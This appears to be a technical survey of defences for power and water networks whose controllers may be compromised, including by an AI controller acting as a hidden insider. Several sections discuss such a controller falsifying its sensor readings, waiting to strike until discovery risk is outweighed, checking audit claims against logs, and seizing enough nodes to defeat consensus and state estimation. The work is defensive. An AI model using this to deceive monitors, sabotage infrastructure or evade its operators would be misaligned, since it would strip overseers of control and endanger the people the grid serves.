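An independent measurement of the total shortfall fixes most of this. A meter where power enters the town, with its own line to the control room, would show that 50 megawatts are missing. The operator can then call up C and D, which reduces the loss to 10 megawatts, the same as if A's failure had been visible. On a real grid, the frequency of the alternating current gives a similar warning, because it drops when generation falls short of demand, and anyone can measure it at a wall socket.

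The operator can't tell from the meter which reports are false. A false report from A would explain the missing 50 megawatts, but so would false reports from B and C, if they delivered nothing while reporting 40 and 10. If the operator knew that only one report was false, it would have to be A's, because no other node reported delivering as much as 50.

Otherwise, the operator could order A to shut down and watch the town's meter. No change would mean that A had been delivering nothing. If A had been delivering what it reported, though, the town would lose another 50 megawatts during the test.

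### Covert attacks

In this example, A carries out a simple covert attack, in which the attacker disturbs the physical process and alters the sensor readings to hide the disturbance. The attacker must control both actuators and sensors. In *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020) worked out when such an attack can do unlimited damage without changing the data a detector receives.

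Their detector remembers the past. At each step it predicts the next readings from its previous estimate and the commands sent, and compares the prediction with what arrives. In a notation that matches the formulas above, an attack changes the prediction error by

> H(Fd + Gu) + a.

Here d is the gap the attack has already created between the real state and the operator's estimate, u is the false command, and a is the amount added to the readings. F describes how the system changes from one step to the next, G how the false command affects it, and H how the state determines the sensor readings.

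An attacker who controls every sensor can set a = −H(Fd + Gu) at every step, so that the prediction error never changes even as the gap grows without limit. An attacker who controls only some of the sensors may or may not succeed. In Sui and colleagues' model, an attacker can succeed exactly when some non-zero combination of false commands and false readings leaves the prediction error completely unchanged.

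An attacker who falsifies only the sensors therefore cannot deceive this detector perfectly. There is no gap before the attack starts, and without a false command the formula reduces to a, which shows up in full. The attack that Liu and colleagues found is undetectable in a single set of readings, but a detector that also uses past readings would register at least a small jump when the attack began. Ordinary noise could hide the jump if the attacker introduced the error slowly.

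An outside attacker has to gain access to both sensors and actuators, as Stuxnet did by infecting the controllers that connected them. An AI controller that sets a battery's output and also reports it already has this access.

Hiding the effect on the rest of the network is harder. If a battery stops discharging, the flow on nearby lines changes, and meters there may record it. A single AI controller can keep that change out of the reported readings only if it also runs the nodes that report them, or if the controllers of those nodes help.

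### How many liars a network can tolerate

An operator's ability to use true readings to detect false ones depends on how many of each there are. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied a system with p sensors, of which an unknown q send arbitrary readings. They proved that the operator can always reconstruct the true state only if any two possible states would, without an attack, produce different readings on more than 2q sensors during the observation period. Since there are only p sensors, q must be less than half of p.

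To see why, suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors, and split those sensors into two groups of q. An attacker who corrupts one group when the first state is true can produce exactly the same readings as an attacker who corrupts the other group when the second state is true, so the operator can't tell which state is true.

More than 2q sensors are not always enough, as the three-meter example shows. A change in A's output affects only two of the three meters, so the operator cannot correct even one false reading from a single set of readings. Readings taken over time help because the true state must change according to the laws of physics. Fawzi and colleagues showed that, given n rounds of readings, almost all linear systems can tolerate corruption of fewer than half their sensors. They assumed that the operator knows the system's equations exactly and that the set of corrupted sensors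 does not change.

Finding the true state can also take too much computation for a large system, although faster methods work in some cases. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha, 2020) extended the approach to non-linear systems, including voltage monitoring on a local power network. Its guarantee likewise holds only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupted and further technical conditions are met.

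A second limit applies when messages must pass through other nodes, any of which might alter them. The sender can send copies along several disjoint paths, which share no intermediate node, so each traitor can corrupt at most one copy. With f traitors, 2f + 1 paths guarantee that most copies arrive intact, while 2f paths could produce a tie. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes this result as classical in computer science. The same requirement applies when nodes spread information by repeatedly combining their neighbours' values.

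Controllers that have to agree on a joint action face a stricter limit. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. With a commander and two lieutenants, one traitor can prevent reliable agreement. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second says he was told to retreat. Either the commander gave conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. In general, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 parties.

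Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, showed that agreement is possible if and only if the traitors number less than a third of all nodes and less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the fewest nodes an attacker would have to remove to split the network. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (2010) describes this as a fundamental limit that no protocol can avoid.

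Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable signatures remove the limit on parties, so loyal parties can agree despite any number of traitors, as long as the loyal ones can reach each other without going through a traitor. But a signature only proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, so a battery's controller can still sign a false reading. Lamport and colleagues also noted that agreement makes every processor use the same input but does not make a faulty input device accurate.

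The table compares one traitor with seven.

| Task | Minimum required | One traitor | Seven traitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the state | 2f + 1 sensors | 3 | 15 |
| Deliver a message | 2f + 1 disjoint paths | 3 | 15 |
| Agree without signatures | 3f + 1 parties | 4 | 22 |

If one AI system runs seven nodes in a ten-node network with one sensor per node, and all seven defect, the network fails all three tests. Making the network larger does not help if the same system also runs seven tenths of the new nodes. These methods offer no guarantee when so many controllers defect together. A later section covers whether they would.

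The failures can also be misleading. One method that Fawzi and colleagues analyse looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings. If seven sensors give consistent false readings and three give accurate ones, the method identifies the three accurate sensors as corrupted, and an operator who trusted the result might disconnect the only reliable sensors. Majority voting over message paths fails in a similar way, because the forged version can win the vote. When agreement fails, uncompromised controllers may take conflicting actions, such as one opening a breaker that another is relying on.

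### Where to put trusted monitors

These limits apply when the operator does not know which components are compromised. An operator who knows certain sensors are trustworthy can use them and ignore the rest, however many of those are compromised.

Trusted sensors are valuable even if the attacker controls the equipment. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) found that the operator can reconstruct the system's state only if a minority of sensors are corrupted, but that no such limit applies to actuators. In some systems, the operator can reconstruct the state even when every actuator is under attack, though they may not be able to stop the attack.

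The algebra of false-data attacks also gives the minimum number of trusted meters needed to rule them out. An attacker has to leave the trusted meters' readings unchanged, so if those readings determine the whole state, which takes at least n meters, the only possible c is zero. The 300-bus test grid has 299 unknown voltage angles, since one serves as the reference, so at least 299 of its 1,122 meters must be trusted, compared with the four an attacker needs at the grid's weakest point.

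A few trusted meters can still protect the most important readings. In the four-source example, the trusted meter protects the reading of total supply, but the sources can still misreport how much each contributes. The operator could therefore find out how much power was missing, but not which sources were withholding it.

Amin and collaborators studied sensor placement in water networks, where each sensor can detect failures in certain pipes. One network with 603 pipes needs 28 sensors to cover all of them. If the planner can afford only 14 and varies their positions at random, the expected detection rate is one half. Another network has 24,681 pipes but needs only 52 sensors, so full coverage may be affordable even in a very large system.

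The detection rates for partial coverage assume that the attacker does not know the sensors' current positions and can hit only a limited number of pipes. An AI system that handles the sensor data would know those positions, and one that runs much of the network might have no such limit.

*Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2026) assumes a better-informed attacker, who knows the network and the defender's strategy. The defender chooses a limited number of nodes to monitor. The attacker picks a fixed number of nodes, falsifies the information they send to their neighbours, and tries to disrupt the network as much as possible without triggering an alarm at any monitor. The method covers networks whose quantities cannot be negative, such as flows of water or traffic.

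Checking every combination of monitors and attacked nodes would take too long on a large network, so Nguyen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the damage. Under certain conditions, this limit is exact and takes no longer to compute for larger networks. They also offer a shortcut for choosing monitor positions. It uses Katz centrality, which measures how strongly a node is connected to the others through direct and indirect links, giving longer routes less weight. It finds good positions, though not always the best ones. Their tests used randomly generated networks, so the shortcut's performance on real infrastructure is still unknown.

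Applying this work to embedded attackers raises two problems besides the need for honest monitors. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many nodes the attacker will use, which is as hard to guess as the attack budget in earlier models. They also concentrate on attacks that stay below the alarm threshold, because a defender can respond to an attack it has detected. An embedded attacker might set off the alarm anyway if it could do enough damage before anyone intervened, or if the response depended on equipment it also controlled. In the four-source example, measuring the shortfall helped only because the operator could control C and D.

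## From 2013: hidden insiders and what limits them instead of a budget

An insider already has access, so an attack budget does not limit it. In the four-source example, whoever controls generator A can withhold its 50 megawatts on any day, but may be able to do it only once. If the utility works out what happened, it will put someone else in charge of A, and the insider will have given up its access to cause one evening's shortage.

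An insider therefore risks losing its position each time it acts. How much this risk restrains it depends on how likely the utility is to notice, whether a better moment is likely to come later, and whether a failed attempt would expose it. Researchers began building game-theoretic models of hidden control in the early 2010s and later added insiders, but few of these models cover all three factors.

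### FlipIt

After hackers broke into the security company RSA in 2011, its researchers responded with a game about attacks that the victim does not notice. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) sets out the game in full. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server, and each can press a button to take control of it at a fixed cost. The attacker's press represents a break-in, and the defender's represents a password change or a clean reinstallation. Neither player can see the other's presses, so the only way to find out who is in control is to press, and a player who already had control has wasted the press. Each player's score is the fraction of time they hold the resource, minus the cost of their presses.

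Suppose a reset costs the defender the value of one day's control, and a break-in costs the attacker the value of four days' control. Each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing their own interval, the defender resets every 8 days and the attacker breaks in every 32. Each break-in falls at a random point between two resets, so it gives the attacker four days of control on average, which cancels its cost. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that in this version the player whose moves cost more always has a net benefit of zero at equilibrium.

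The defender can do better still by resetting slightly more often than every eight days. An average break-in is then not worth the effort, and the attacker should give up. An attacker who learns the schedule is harder to drive out, because it can break in just after each reset and keep control until the next one. The defender would then have to reset more often than every four days or randomize the intervals. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution, the attacker can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make resets easy, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy.

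This advice assumes that breaking in is costly for the attacker. An AI controller already has the password, and the utility will normally give it the new one. In the FlipIt formulas, as the attacker's cost falls towards zero, the defender's best rate of resetting does too, and the attacker holds the resource almost all the time. Reinstalling the controller from a clean copy would remove a hacker's changes, but not a tendency that the clean copy shares. To regain control, the utility would have to hand the node to a different system or to a person, which costs far more than changing a password.

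FlipIt also has no penalty for discovery. An attacker who loses the resource can spend more to take it back the next day, whereas a utility that catches an insider is unlikely to rehire it.

### Insiders who can help either side

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Stealthy attacks meets insider threats*, added a third player to FlipIt, an insider who sells information to the attacker. In 2016, Feng, Zheng and colleagues, in *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, let the insider work for either side. In the later game, the attacker learns of each reset only after a delay, for example when a stolen password stops working. The insider can shorten the delay by tipping off the attacker, or lengthen it by doing extra security work. Its payoff is

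> a share of the defender's payoff + payment from the attacker − the cost of its effort and of the risk of detection.

The insider always hurts the defender in the 2015 game, but in the 2016 game an insider with a large enough stake in the organisation and low enough costs protects the system so well that the attacker gives up. The 2016 paper also explains why a fixed reset schedule is a poor defence against an attacker who sees some of the resets. If the attacker notices resets 12 days apart and then 18 days apart, the interval must divide both numbers, so it is at most six days. A few more observations would reveal it exactly.

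Detection enters this game only as a running cost, proportional to how much the insider helps. Nobody ever catches the insider and removes it.

A real defender may not know what kind of insider it has. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) models a defender that knows only the probabilities of three kinds. A malicious insider steals part of whatever the defender controls, a corrupt one does the same for payment from the attacker, and an inadvertent one leaks by mistake. The insider can affect at most a fixed share of the resource, always less than all of it.

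In the example above, the defender's net benefit without an insider is 0.75, where 1 would mean permanent control at no cost. A corrupt insider who can take half of what the defender holds reduces this to 0.25. At the new equilibrium, the outside attacker also breaks in twice as often, because the defender has less to protect. If the insider could take three quarters, the defender would gain nothing by playing.

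Jiao and colleagues also found that cheaper resets can leave the defender worse off. Suppose a malicious insider can again take half, and stealing is worthwhile only if the defender controls the resource more than 80 per cent of the time. If a reset costs half as much as a break-in, the defender is in control 75 per cent of the time, the insider does not steal, and the defender's benefit is 0.5. If a reset costs a sixth as much, the defender is in control more than 80 per cent of the time, the insider steals, and the defender's benefit falls to 0.33. Holding the resource less often does not deter the other two kinds of insider, because neither profits directly from what the defender holds.

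Jiao and colleagues recommend one strategy that allows for all three kinds over repeated attempts to identify the insider. In their tests, it did better overall than strategies designed for one kind, and its advantage grew as the insider's type changed more unpredictably. But the attacker's strategy changed along with the defender's, so part of the gain may come from a milder attacker.

### Pay, penalties and probing

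Two recent games put an insider into a physical system. In Xin, Xu and Hong (2026), in *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider*, the defender of a small power grid chooses a salary, x. The insider then chooses y, the probability of leaking information about the grid's layout, and three outside attackers decide how much false data to inject. The insider's payoff is

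> (V − βx)y + x,

where V is the value of the bribe and β measures the penalty for betrayal, which is larger for a better-paid insider. The insider leaks everything if V is greater than βx and nothing if it is smaller. With the paper's default values, V = 3 and β = 1, a salary just above 3 buys complete loyalty.

A defender who assumed there was no insider would pay only about 1.6 and, by the paper's formulas, would expect salary and damage to total 4.0. But the insider would leak at that salary, raising the total to 7.0. Paying just over 3 reduces it to 4.5. The defender can also exaggerate how strictly it audits. If the insider believed β was 1.2, a salary just above 2.5 would be enough.

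Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats*, needed neither a salary nor a bribe. Their insider belongs to a two-member team and secretly pursues a different goal. It pays a "disciplinary risk" of

> ρ(u − u*)²,

where u is what it does, u* is what the team expects it to do, and ρ is how much it minds standing out. A large ρ produces a cautious insider that strays only slightly from the plan, and a small ρ an openly aggressive one.

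The other team member has to infer what the insider is doing from how the system moves. Xu and colleagues simulated a car changing lanes in front of another whose driver pretends to make room but wants a collision, to claim insurance. The car in front makes small extra speed changes and uses the other car's reactions to estimate the insider's rule of behaviour. It then adjusts its own driving until the gap is back to a safe 73 metres. Starting four seconds late slowed the recovery.

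A grid operator could do something similar by slightly varying a battery's set-point and checking the response. But the method assumes that both players can see the true state of the system, so the operator would need an independent channel for observing it. It also assumes that the insider follows a steady rule whose general form is known. If the insider does exactly what the team expects until the day it strikes, the operator has nothing to estimate beforehand.

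### Drift and strike

An insider can also use the time before an attack to make the operator more vulnerable. Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security*, simulated this on a local power line with a substation at one end, customers in the middle and a generator at the far end. The attacker has already taken over the generator's reactive power, which does no useful work but raises or lowers the voltage. The operator controls a transformer at the substation.

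The attacker pushes the voltage a little each minute, and the operator adjusts the transformer to cancel the change. Each correction is reasonable, but after enough of them the transformer is near the end of its range. The attacker waits until swinging the generator as far as it will go in the other direction would put the customers' voltage more than 7 per cent away from normal, beyond the 5 per cent tolerance, and then does so. The transformer can move only one step a minute, so the voltage stays out of bounds for several minutes.

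Backhaus and colleagues trained simulated operators by reinforcement learning, one with no attacker and another with an attacker present in half of the runs. They performed about equally well for the first 50 minutes of the test, when nobody was attacking. After the attacker arrived, the first operator followed the slow drift and was struck repeatedly. The second had learned not to follow such drifts and kept the transformer nearly steady. The customers' voltage never left the permitted range, although the generator's did for short periods.

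Operators did poorly when an attacker was present in fewer than a tenth of their training runs, and performance levelled off from about a fifth. This is partly because operators that rarely meet an attacker see too few examples to learn from. Defenders can therefore include attacks in training far more often than they expect them to occur. The test favoured the operator, because it faced the same attacker it had trained against, and that attacker followed a fixed rule. An attacker that knew how the operator had trained might drift differently.

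Backhaus and colleagues also asked whether the generator was worth having. With a 1 per cent chance that an attacker controlled it, they estimated the cost of poor voltage at 108 dollars per hour for each megawatt of generator capacity, more than the 80 dollars the energy was worth. The estimate assumes one sensitive customer who loses 300 dollars each time the voltage goes wrong, so the figure could easily be different elsewhere. It does suggest that planners can limit the size of the equipment that a single controller commands, which they can do without catching anybody.

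The attacker in these simulations needs no budget, but it has no reason to hold back. After a strike, it can start drifting again and strike a second time, because the operator never takes the generator away from it.

### When an insider should strike

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what changes when discovery ends the insider's career. Let q(t) be the chance that an attack succeeds if the insider launches it at time t. This might grow as the utility gives the insider more equipment and relies on it more. Let h be the rate at which the utility discovers insiders, so that the chance of remaining undiscovered until time t is exp(−ht). The insider chooses t to maximise

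> q(t)exp(−ht).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q′/q = h. The insider waits as long as q′/q, the percentage growth rate of its chance of success, is higher than h, the risk of discovery per unit of time.

Suppose that the chance of success, q, starts at 20 per cent and rises by ten percentage points a year. If h is 0.2 a year, the insider waits three years, until q reaches 50 per cent. It has a 55 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance of success is about 27 per cent. If the utility doubles h to 0.4, the insider strikes after six months, and its overall chance of success falls to about 20 per cent.

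| Discovery rate, h (per year) | Wait before striking | Discovered first | Strikes and fails | Strikes and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 years | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 3 years | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 6 months | 18% | 61% | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | none | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Better surveillance helps at first by making it dangerous for the insider to wait. Beyond a rate of 0.5 it adds nothing in this model, because the insider strikes on its first day and still has its initial 20 per cent chance of success. Better surveillance can also make the utility's record look worse. When h doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the utility discovers 18 per cent of insiders before they act, down from 45 per cent, even though fewer attacks succeed.

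If the utility gives the insider less authority, halving q at every date, the insider waits just as long as before but is half as likely to succeed, whatever the value of h. Restricting new controllers matters most, because strong surveillance encourages an early attack.

The model allows only one attempt. If a failed attack looks like an ordinary malfunction, the insider may get another. Let f be the chance that a failure costs the insider its position. If q stays constant and the insider keeps trying, its chance of eventually succeeding is

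> q / (q + f(1 − q)).

When q is 0.2, this is 20 per cent if every failure leads to removal, 33 per cent if half do, and 71 per cent if one in ten does. Investigating near misses may therefore be worth more than looking harder for insiders who have not yet acted.

Real insiders do not know h, and can change it by behaving more carefully. Companies also replace old AI models with new ones, for reasons that have little to do with suspicion. For an insider that cares only about what it can do itself, routine replacement has the same effect as a higher h. A utility that replaced its controllers every year might therefore prompt an early attack from an insider that would otherwise have waited.

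### Volt Typhoon

The nearest real case is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. In February 2024, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and their partners reported that the group had broken into the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and administrative tools that were already installed, which made their activity hard to distinguish from routine maintenance. They also returned to the same victims repeatedly, partly to check that their access still worked, much as a FlipIt attacker would.

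The choice of targets made little sense for spying, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt equipment during a major crisis or conflict with the United States. China denies involvement. If the agencies are right, Volt Typhoon had reached the stage the timing model describes, in which an attacker has access and is choosing when to use it, but it was waiting for an outside event rather than a steadily improving chance of success. An attack in peacetime would have exposed the hackers' methods for little gain.

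An intruder could also plausibly go undiscovered for five years at the rates in the table. If h were 0.2, about 37 per cent of intruders would last that long. The known cases are not enough to estimate h, because nobody can count the intruders who are still hidden.

Volt Typhoon differs from an embedded attacker in several ways. It had to break in, so defenders had a route to find and close. The agencies found the group mainly in office networks, so it would still have had to reach the control systems. The hackers also work for a government that has to consider retaliation. Volt Typhoon has not carried out the disruption that the agencies feared, so the case is evidence that capable attackers can wait patiently, but it doesn't show how much damage they could do.

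### Do the same things restrain an AI system?

The insider games were written with people in mind, and their payoffs are largely salaries, bribes and punishments. A salary has no obvious equivalent for an AI controller. In Xin and colleagues' formula, higher pay deters betrayal because the insider has more to lose. If the controller has no use for money, x drops out and the defender has nothing to adjust. Feng and colleagues' insider is helpful because it has a stake in the organisation. It is similarly hard to give software such a stake except by training it to want what the utility wants, and the controller is a threat only because that training does not reliably work.

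Bribes also matter less. An AI system that acts on its own account does not need a buyer, so the corrupt insider largely disappears from the list, but so do the payments and secret meetings that often give human insiders away. Inadvertent insiders remain, because an AI system can leak information or follow a planted instruction without any aim of its own, and threats will not deter it from making mistakes.

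Fear of punishment is the hardest limit to judge. Prison and disgrace would not deter a controller, but the utility can switch it off, retrain it or give its node to something else. That threat would deter a system that needs its position to achieve its goal, even if it does not value its own survival. It would have little effect on a system that expects to be replaced next month anyway, or one that expects its successor to pursue the same goal.

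Bluffing about audits is also less dependable. Xin and colleagues assume that the insider believes the defender's exaggerated account of its auditing, but a controller that also handles the audit logs could check that account against them. The utility might do better to keep real inspections out of the controller's view and vary their timing, for the same reason that a FlipIt defender randomises its resets.

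The disciplinary-risk term and the timing model carry over better, because they don't require the insider to have human motives, only to pursue some goal and do worse if the utility catches it. They fail for a system that turns against the operator without a plan, for example because an unusual input triggers bad behaviour. Such a system does not weigh the risk of discovery, so it may attack at a time that a strategic insider would avoid.

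Even a calculating insider has reason to fear exposure only while the utility can still act on it. If A's controller also runs the breaker that would disconnect A, the utility may be unable to act. How much harm the controller can do then depends on the equipment it commands.

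## From 2015: attackers who command the equipment

An attacker who controls a node can do more harm than one who disables it, because the attacker can choose the node's output. *Security Assessment of Electricity Distribution Networks under DER Node Compromises* (Shelar and Amin, 2016) models this as a defender-attacker-defender game in which the attacker takes over small generators and sets their output.

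### Small generators with false set-points

The game takes place on a distribution network, the local part of a grid that carries power from a substation to customers. Its lines branch like a tree, with the substation at the root. Some nodes have solar panels or other small generators, which feed the network through inverters. An inverter can supply ordinary power, called real power, and can also supply or draw reactive power, which affects the voltage.

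The defender moves first and secures up to B generators, which the attacker then cannot capture. The attacker captures up to M of the others at the same moment and gives each a false set-point. Finally, the operator chooses new set-points for the remaining generators and, if necessary, cuts part of the customers' demand. In symbols, the game is

> min over u, max over (δ, s), min over φ, of L.

Here u lists the secured generators, δ lists the captured ones, s gives the false set-points of the captured generators, φ is the operator's response and L is the loss. In the earlier three-stage model, an attack was only a list of components to remove. This model adds s, which lets the attacker choose an output for each captured generator.

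The loss has three parts: the worst drop below the permitted voltage at any node, the cost of the demand the operator cuts, and the power lost in the lines, which Shelar and Amin keep small. They leave out damage to equipment.

An inverter rejects any set-point beyond its rating, and a solar panel cannot consume real power. Shelar and Amin proved that, within these limits, the attacker's best false set-point is always to supply no real power and draw as much reactive power as the inverter allows. This is worse for the operator than switching the generator off, because it removes the generator's output and also lowers the voltage further.

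The size of the difference follows from their simplified power-flow model. Capturing a generator lowers the square of the voltage at a given node by

> 2[Rp + X(q + c)],

where p and q are the real and reactive power that the generator was supplying and c is its rating. R and X are the resistance and reactance of the lines that the generator and the node share on their routes from the substation. Switching the generator off would lower it by only 2[Rp + Xq]. With the line values from Shelar and Amin's test network, and a generator that was previously supporting the voltage as well as it could, capture does about 75 per cent more harm than switching off.

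### Which generators to capture and which to secure

R and X increase with the length of the shared route. The attacker therefore does most harm at a node by capturing generators far down the same branch, and capturing a cluster does more harm than capturing the same number of generators scattered around the network. In one of Shelar and Amin's examples, all the generators and lines are identical and the attacker can capture two generators. Capturing two on the same branch lowers the voltage at the weakest node by nine units, while capturing one of those and one on another branch lowers it by six.

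To find the worst attack, their method takes each node in turn, picks the M generators whose capture would lower that node's voltage most, and keeps the most damaging result. The operator's response may change which attack is best, so the method alternates between finding the attack and finding the response until an attack repeats. On a 37-node test network with 14 generators, this took two or three rounds, while a standard technique for interdiction problems usually failed to find the best attack in 200. Shelar and Amin proved that a version of their method finds the worst attack when every line has the same ratio of resistance to reactance and the simplified power-flow model applies.

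The operator's best response is to run the remaining generators at their full rating, with a mix of real and reactive power that suits the lines. Cutting demand helps most at the far ends of the network. As the attacker captures more generators, the operator at first cuts more demand but then makes no further cuts, because cutting demand elsewhere would do more harm than the improvement in voltage would justify.

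Each additional captured generator also worsens the voltage problem less than the one before, because the attacker takes the most harmful ones first. In the four-source example, each additional capture did more harm than the last because the reserve ran out, but Shelar and Amin's network has a substation that can replace any power the generators stop supplying.

The defender's best first move is to secure generators level by level, starting at the far ends of the network and working back towards the substation. If the budget covers only part of a level, the defender should spread the secured generators in that level evenly across the branches, so that no large cluster is left unprotected. The proof covers only symmetric networks with identical generators, so on a real network this strategy is a starting point.

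### What the game still assumes

Shelar and Amin give several reasons for capping the number of captured generators at M. The generators differ in make and design, some owners protect them more carefully than others, and an attacker may know how to break into only some of them. These are all obstacles to breaking in, and an embedded attacker does not face them, so M is the number of generators it commands.

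They describe the attacker as an external threat, although they add in their conclusion that it could be a malicious insider in the control centre. Such an insider could send false set-points without breaking into any generator, but the game applies the same cap.

The operator in the game also knows which generators the attacker has captured. Shelar and Amin suggest checking whether a generator draws reactive power when demand is high. A generator that hasn't been captured should be supplying it then, so one that draws it is probably captured. The test fails if a captured generator's controller falsifies its readings. The controller could also switch the generator off, which would do less harm but might look like a drop in output caused by a passing cloud.

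Shelar and Amin also assume that losing every generator on one distribution network would barely affect the frequency of the wider grid, because the substation can quickly make up a shortfall of around 50 megawatts, more than those generators are likely to supply. They note that this no longer holds if an attacker captures generators on many distribution networks at once. An AI system that a vendor had installed across a whole country could do that.

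### A battery that charges during a shortage

Unlike solar panels, batteries can draw real power. Suppose generator A and battery D in the four-source example both stop working. B and C can supply 70 megawatts, so the town is 30 megawatts short. If A stops working but D's controller makes the battery charge at 20 megawatts, the town and the battery together need 120 megawatts, and the town is 50 megawatts short.

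Like the 40-megawatt battery in the first section, a turned D counts twice, which changes the worst attacks.

| Sources attacked | Worst attack if D can only fail | Worst attack if D can also charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 10 MW short | A: 10 MW short |
| 2 | A, B: 50 MW short | A, B or A, D: 50 MW short |
| 3 | A, B, C: 80 MW short | A, B, D: 90 MW short |
| 4 | All: 100 MW short | All: 100 MW short |

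D is the smallest source, so a planner who ranked the sources by size would protect it last. In the original version, D was part of the worst attack only when the attacker could hit every source. Now it is as good a second target as B, which has twice its capacity, and it replaces C in the worst attack on three sources.

On its own, D still causes no shortage. A, B and C can supply exactly the 120 megawatts that the town and the battery would need, leaving no reserve. These figures hold only if D has room to charge. A full battery could only withhold its power, though its controller might make room by discharging it earlier in the day.

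An independent breaker, which D's controller cannot command, limits the damage. Opening it stops the charging, and the shortage falls from 50 megawatts to 30. The operator can't make D discharge, so the battery's 20 megawatts are still missing. In general, an independent breaker changes a turned node into a disabled one, which the older interdiction models can handle.

An operator who does not know whether D is lying can open the breaker and watch the town's independent meter, as in the earlier test of A. If the operator guesses wrong, the town loses 20 megawatts until the operator closes the breaker again.

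### How much control is left

Without a breaker, the operator has to use the equipment still under its control to counteract the equipment that isn't. Control theorists call it a partial loss of control authority when some actuators stop responding to commands and may produce any output in their range. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) begins with an accident on the International Space Station. After the Nauka module docked in 2021, a software fault fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed against Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

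Standard control methods are poorly suited to such failures. Robust control works when disturbances are much smaller than the controls. Adaptive control estimates unknown quantities, which is difficult if an adversary keeps changing them. Fault-tolerant control mostly deals with actuators that stick in one position or lose strength.

Bouvier and Ornik write the system as

> rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + Cw,

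where x is the state, A describes how it changes by itself, u is what the operator still commands and w is what the hostile actuators do. Let U and W be the sets of possible values of u and w. The control that remains after cancelling any hostile input is

> Z = all z in BU such that z − Cw is in BU for every w in W.

BU is the set of effects that the honest actuators can produce. Z is the set of net pushes z that the honest actuators can deliver whatever the hostile ones do.

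Suppose a system moves along a single line, and its honest actuators can push with any strength from −5 to 5 and its hostile ones from −3 to 3. If the operator wants a net push of 2 and the hostile actuators push −3, the honest ones must push 5, which is their limit. A net push of 3 would require 6, which they can't supply. Z therefore runs from −2 to 2. If the hostile actuators could push from −6 to 6, the operator couldn't guarantee even a net push of zero, and Z would be empty.

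A system with some control left may still respond slowly. Before the loss, all the actuators together could push with a strength of 8, but afterwards only 2 is guaranteed. If no other force acts on the system, moving it a given distance may now take four times as long. Bouvier and Ornik measure resilience by the ratio of these times. On a grid, a slow recovery may come too late, because equipment can overheat or trip while the operator is still correcting the fault.

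They also simplify the problem with a theorem by Otomar Hájek. The operator can bring the system to rest despite every hostile input exactly when the pushes in Z alone could do so. If Z contains some control in every direction, the only other requirement is that the system does not run away by itself. Stricter conditions apply when Z covers only some directions.

When several identical controllers defect, each one both weakens the operator and strengthens the attack. Suppose a grid has ten batteries that can each push from −1 to 1. If four defect, the other six can cancel them with 2 to spare. If five defect, the other five can cancel them but have nothing left to correct an existing problem. If six defect, Z is empty. The honest batteries need a majority of the capacity, much as honest sensors needed a majority in the work on false readings.

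All this assumes that the operator has real-time readings of what the hostile actuators are doing. Bouvier and Ornik put a sensor on every actuator, including those the operator no longer controls. An AI controller that runs both a battery and its sensor may falsify the readings. Suppose the hostile actuators push 3 but their sensors show −3. The operator pushes 3 to cancel the reported input, and the total is 6, twice what it would have been if the operator had done nothing.

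With an independent measurement of the combined effect, the operator could prevent this by subtracting what the honest actuators contributed and treating the rest as hostile. The operator would need to know which actuators are honest, but not what each hostile one is doing.

### One hostile generator in a larger grid

Bouvier, Nandanoori and Ornik (2023), in *Losing Control of your Network?*, asked what happens to the rest of a network when the operator cannot cancel the hostile inputs in one part. If that part is stable by itself, its tendency to return to normal limits the damage there. In the one-line example, the hostile push can be as large as 6 and the operator can cancel up to 5, leaving at most 1. If the system also returns towards rest at a rate of *a* times its distance from rest, it settles no further than 1/*a* from rest.

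The disturbance can still spread through the connections to other parts. Bouvier and colleagues give two conditions under which the operator can restore the rest of the network. One is

> γγ_N ≤ αα_N,

where γ measures how strongly the hostile part affects the rest, γ_N measures the effect in the other direction, and α and α_N measure how stable the rest and the hostile part are by themselves. The other condition is that the remaining controls outweigh the disturbance that reaches them. The result also requires enough actuators to push the healthy part in every direction. With fewer, the operator may be able to keep the disturbance within a calculated limit but not remove it.

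They tested the theory on a small grid with four generators, one of them hostile. The condition barely held: its left side was 0.0399 and its right side was 0.0401. The hostile generator's voltage stayed away from its target, and its neighbour's voltage was slightly off. The other two generators were unaffected.

The theorem offered no guarantee for the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid with ten generators, when the operator lost control of the generator at bus 39. The condition failed because its left side was about 63,000 and its right side 0.0057. The calculated limit on the disturbance grew exponentially, but in the simulation the disturbance stayed bounded.

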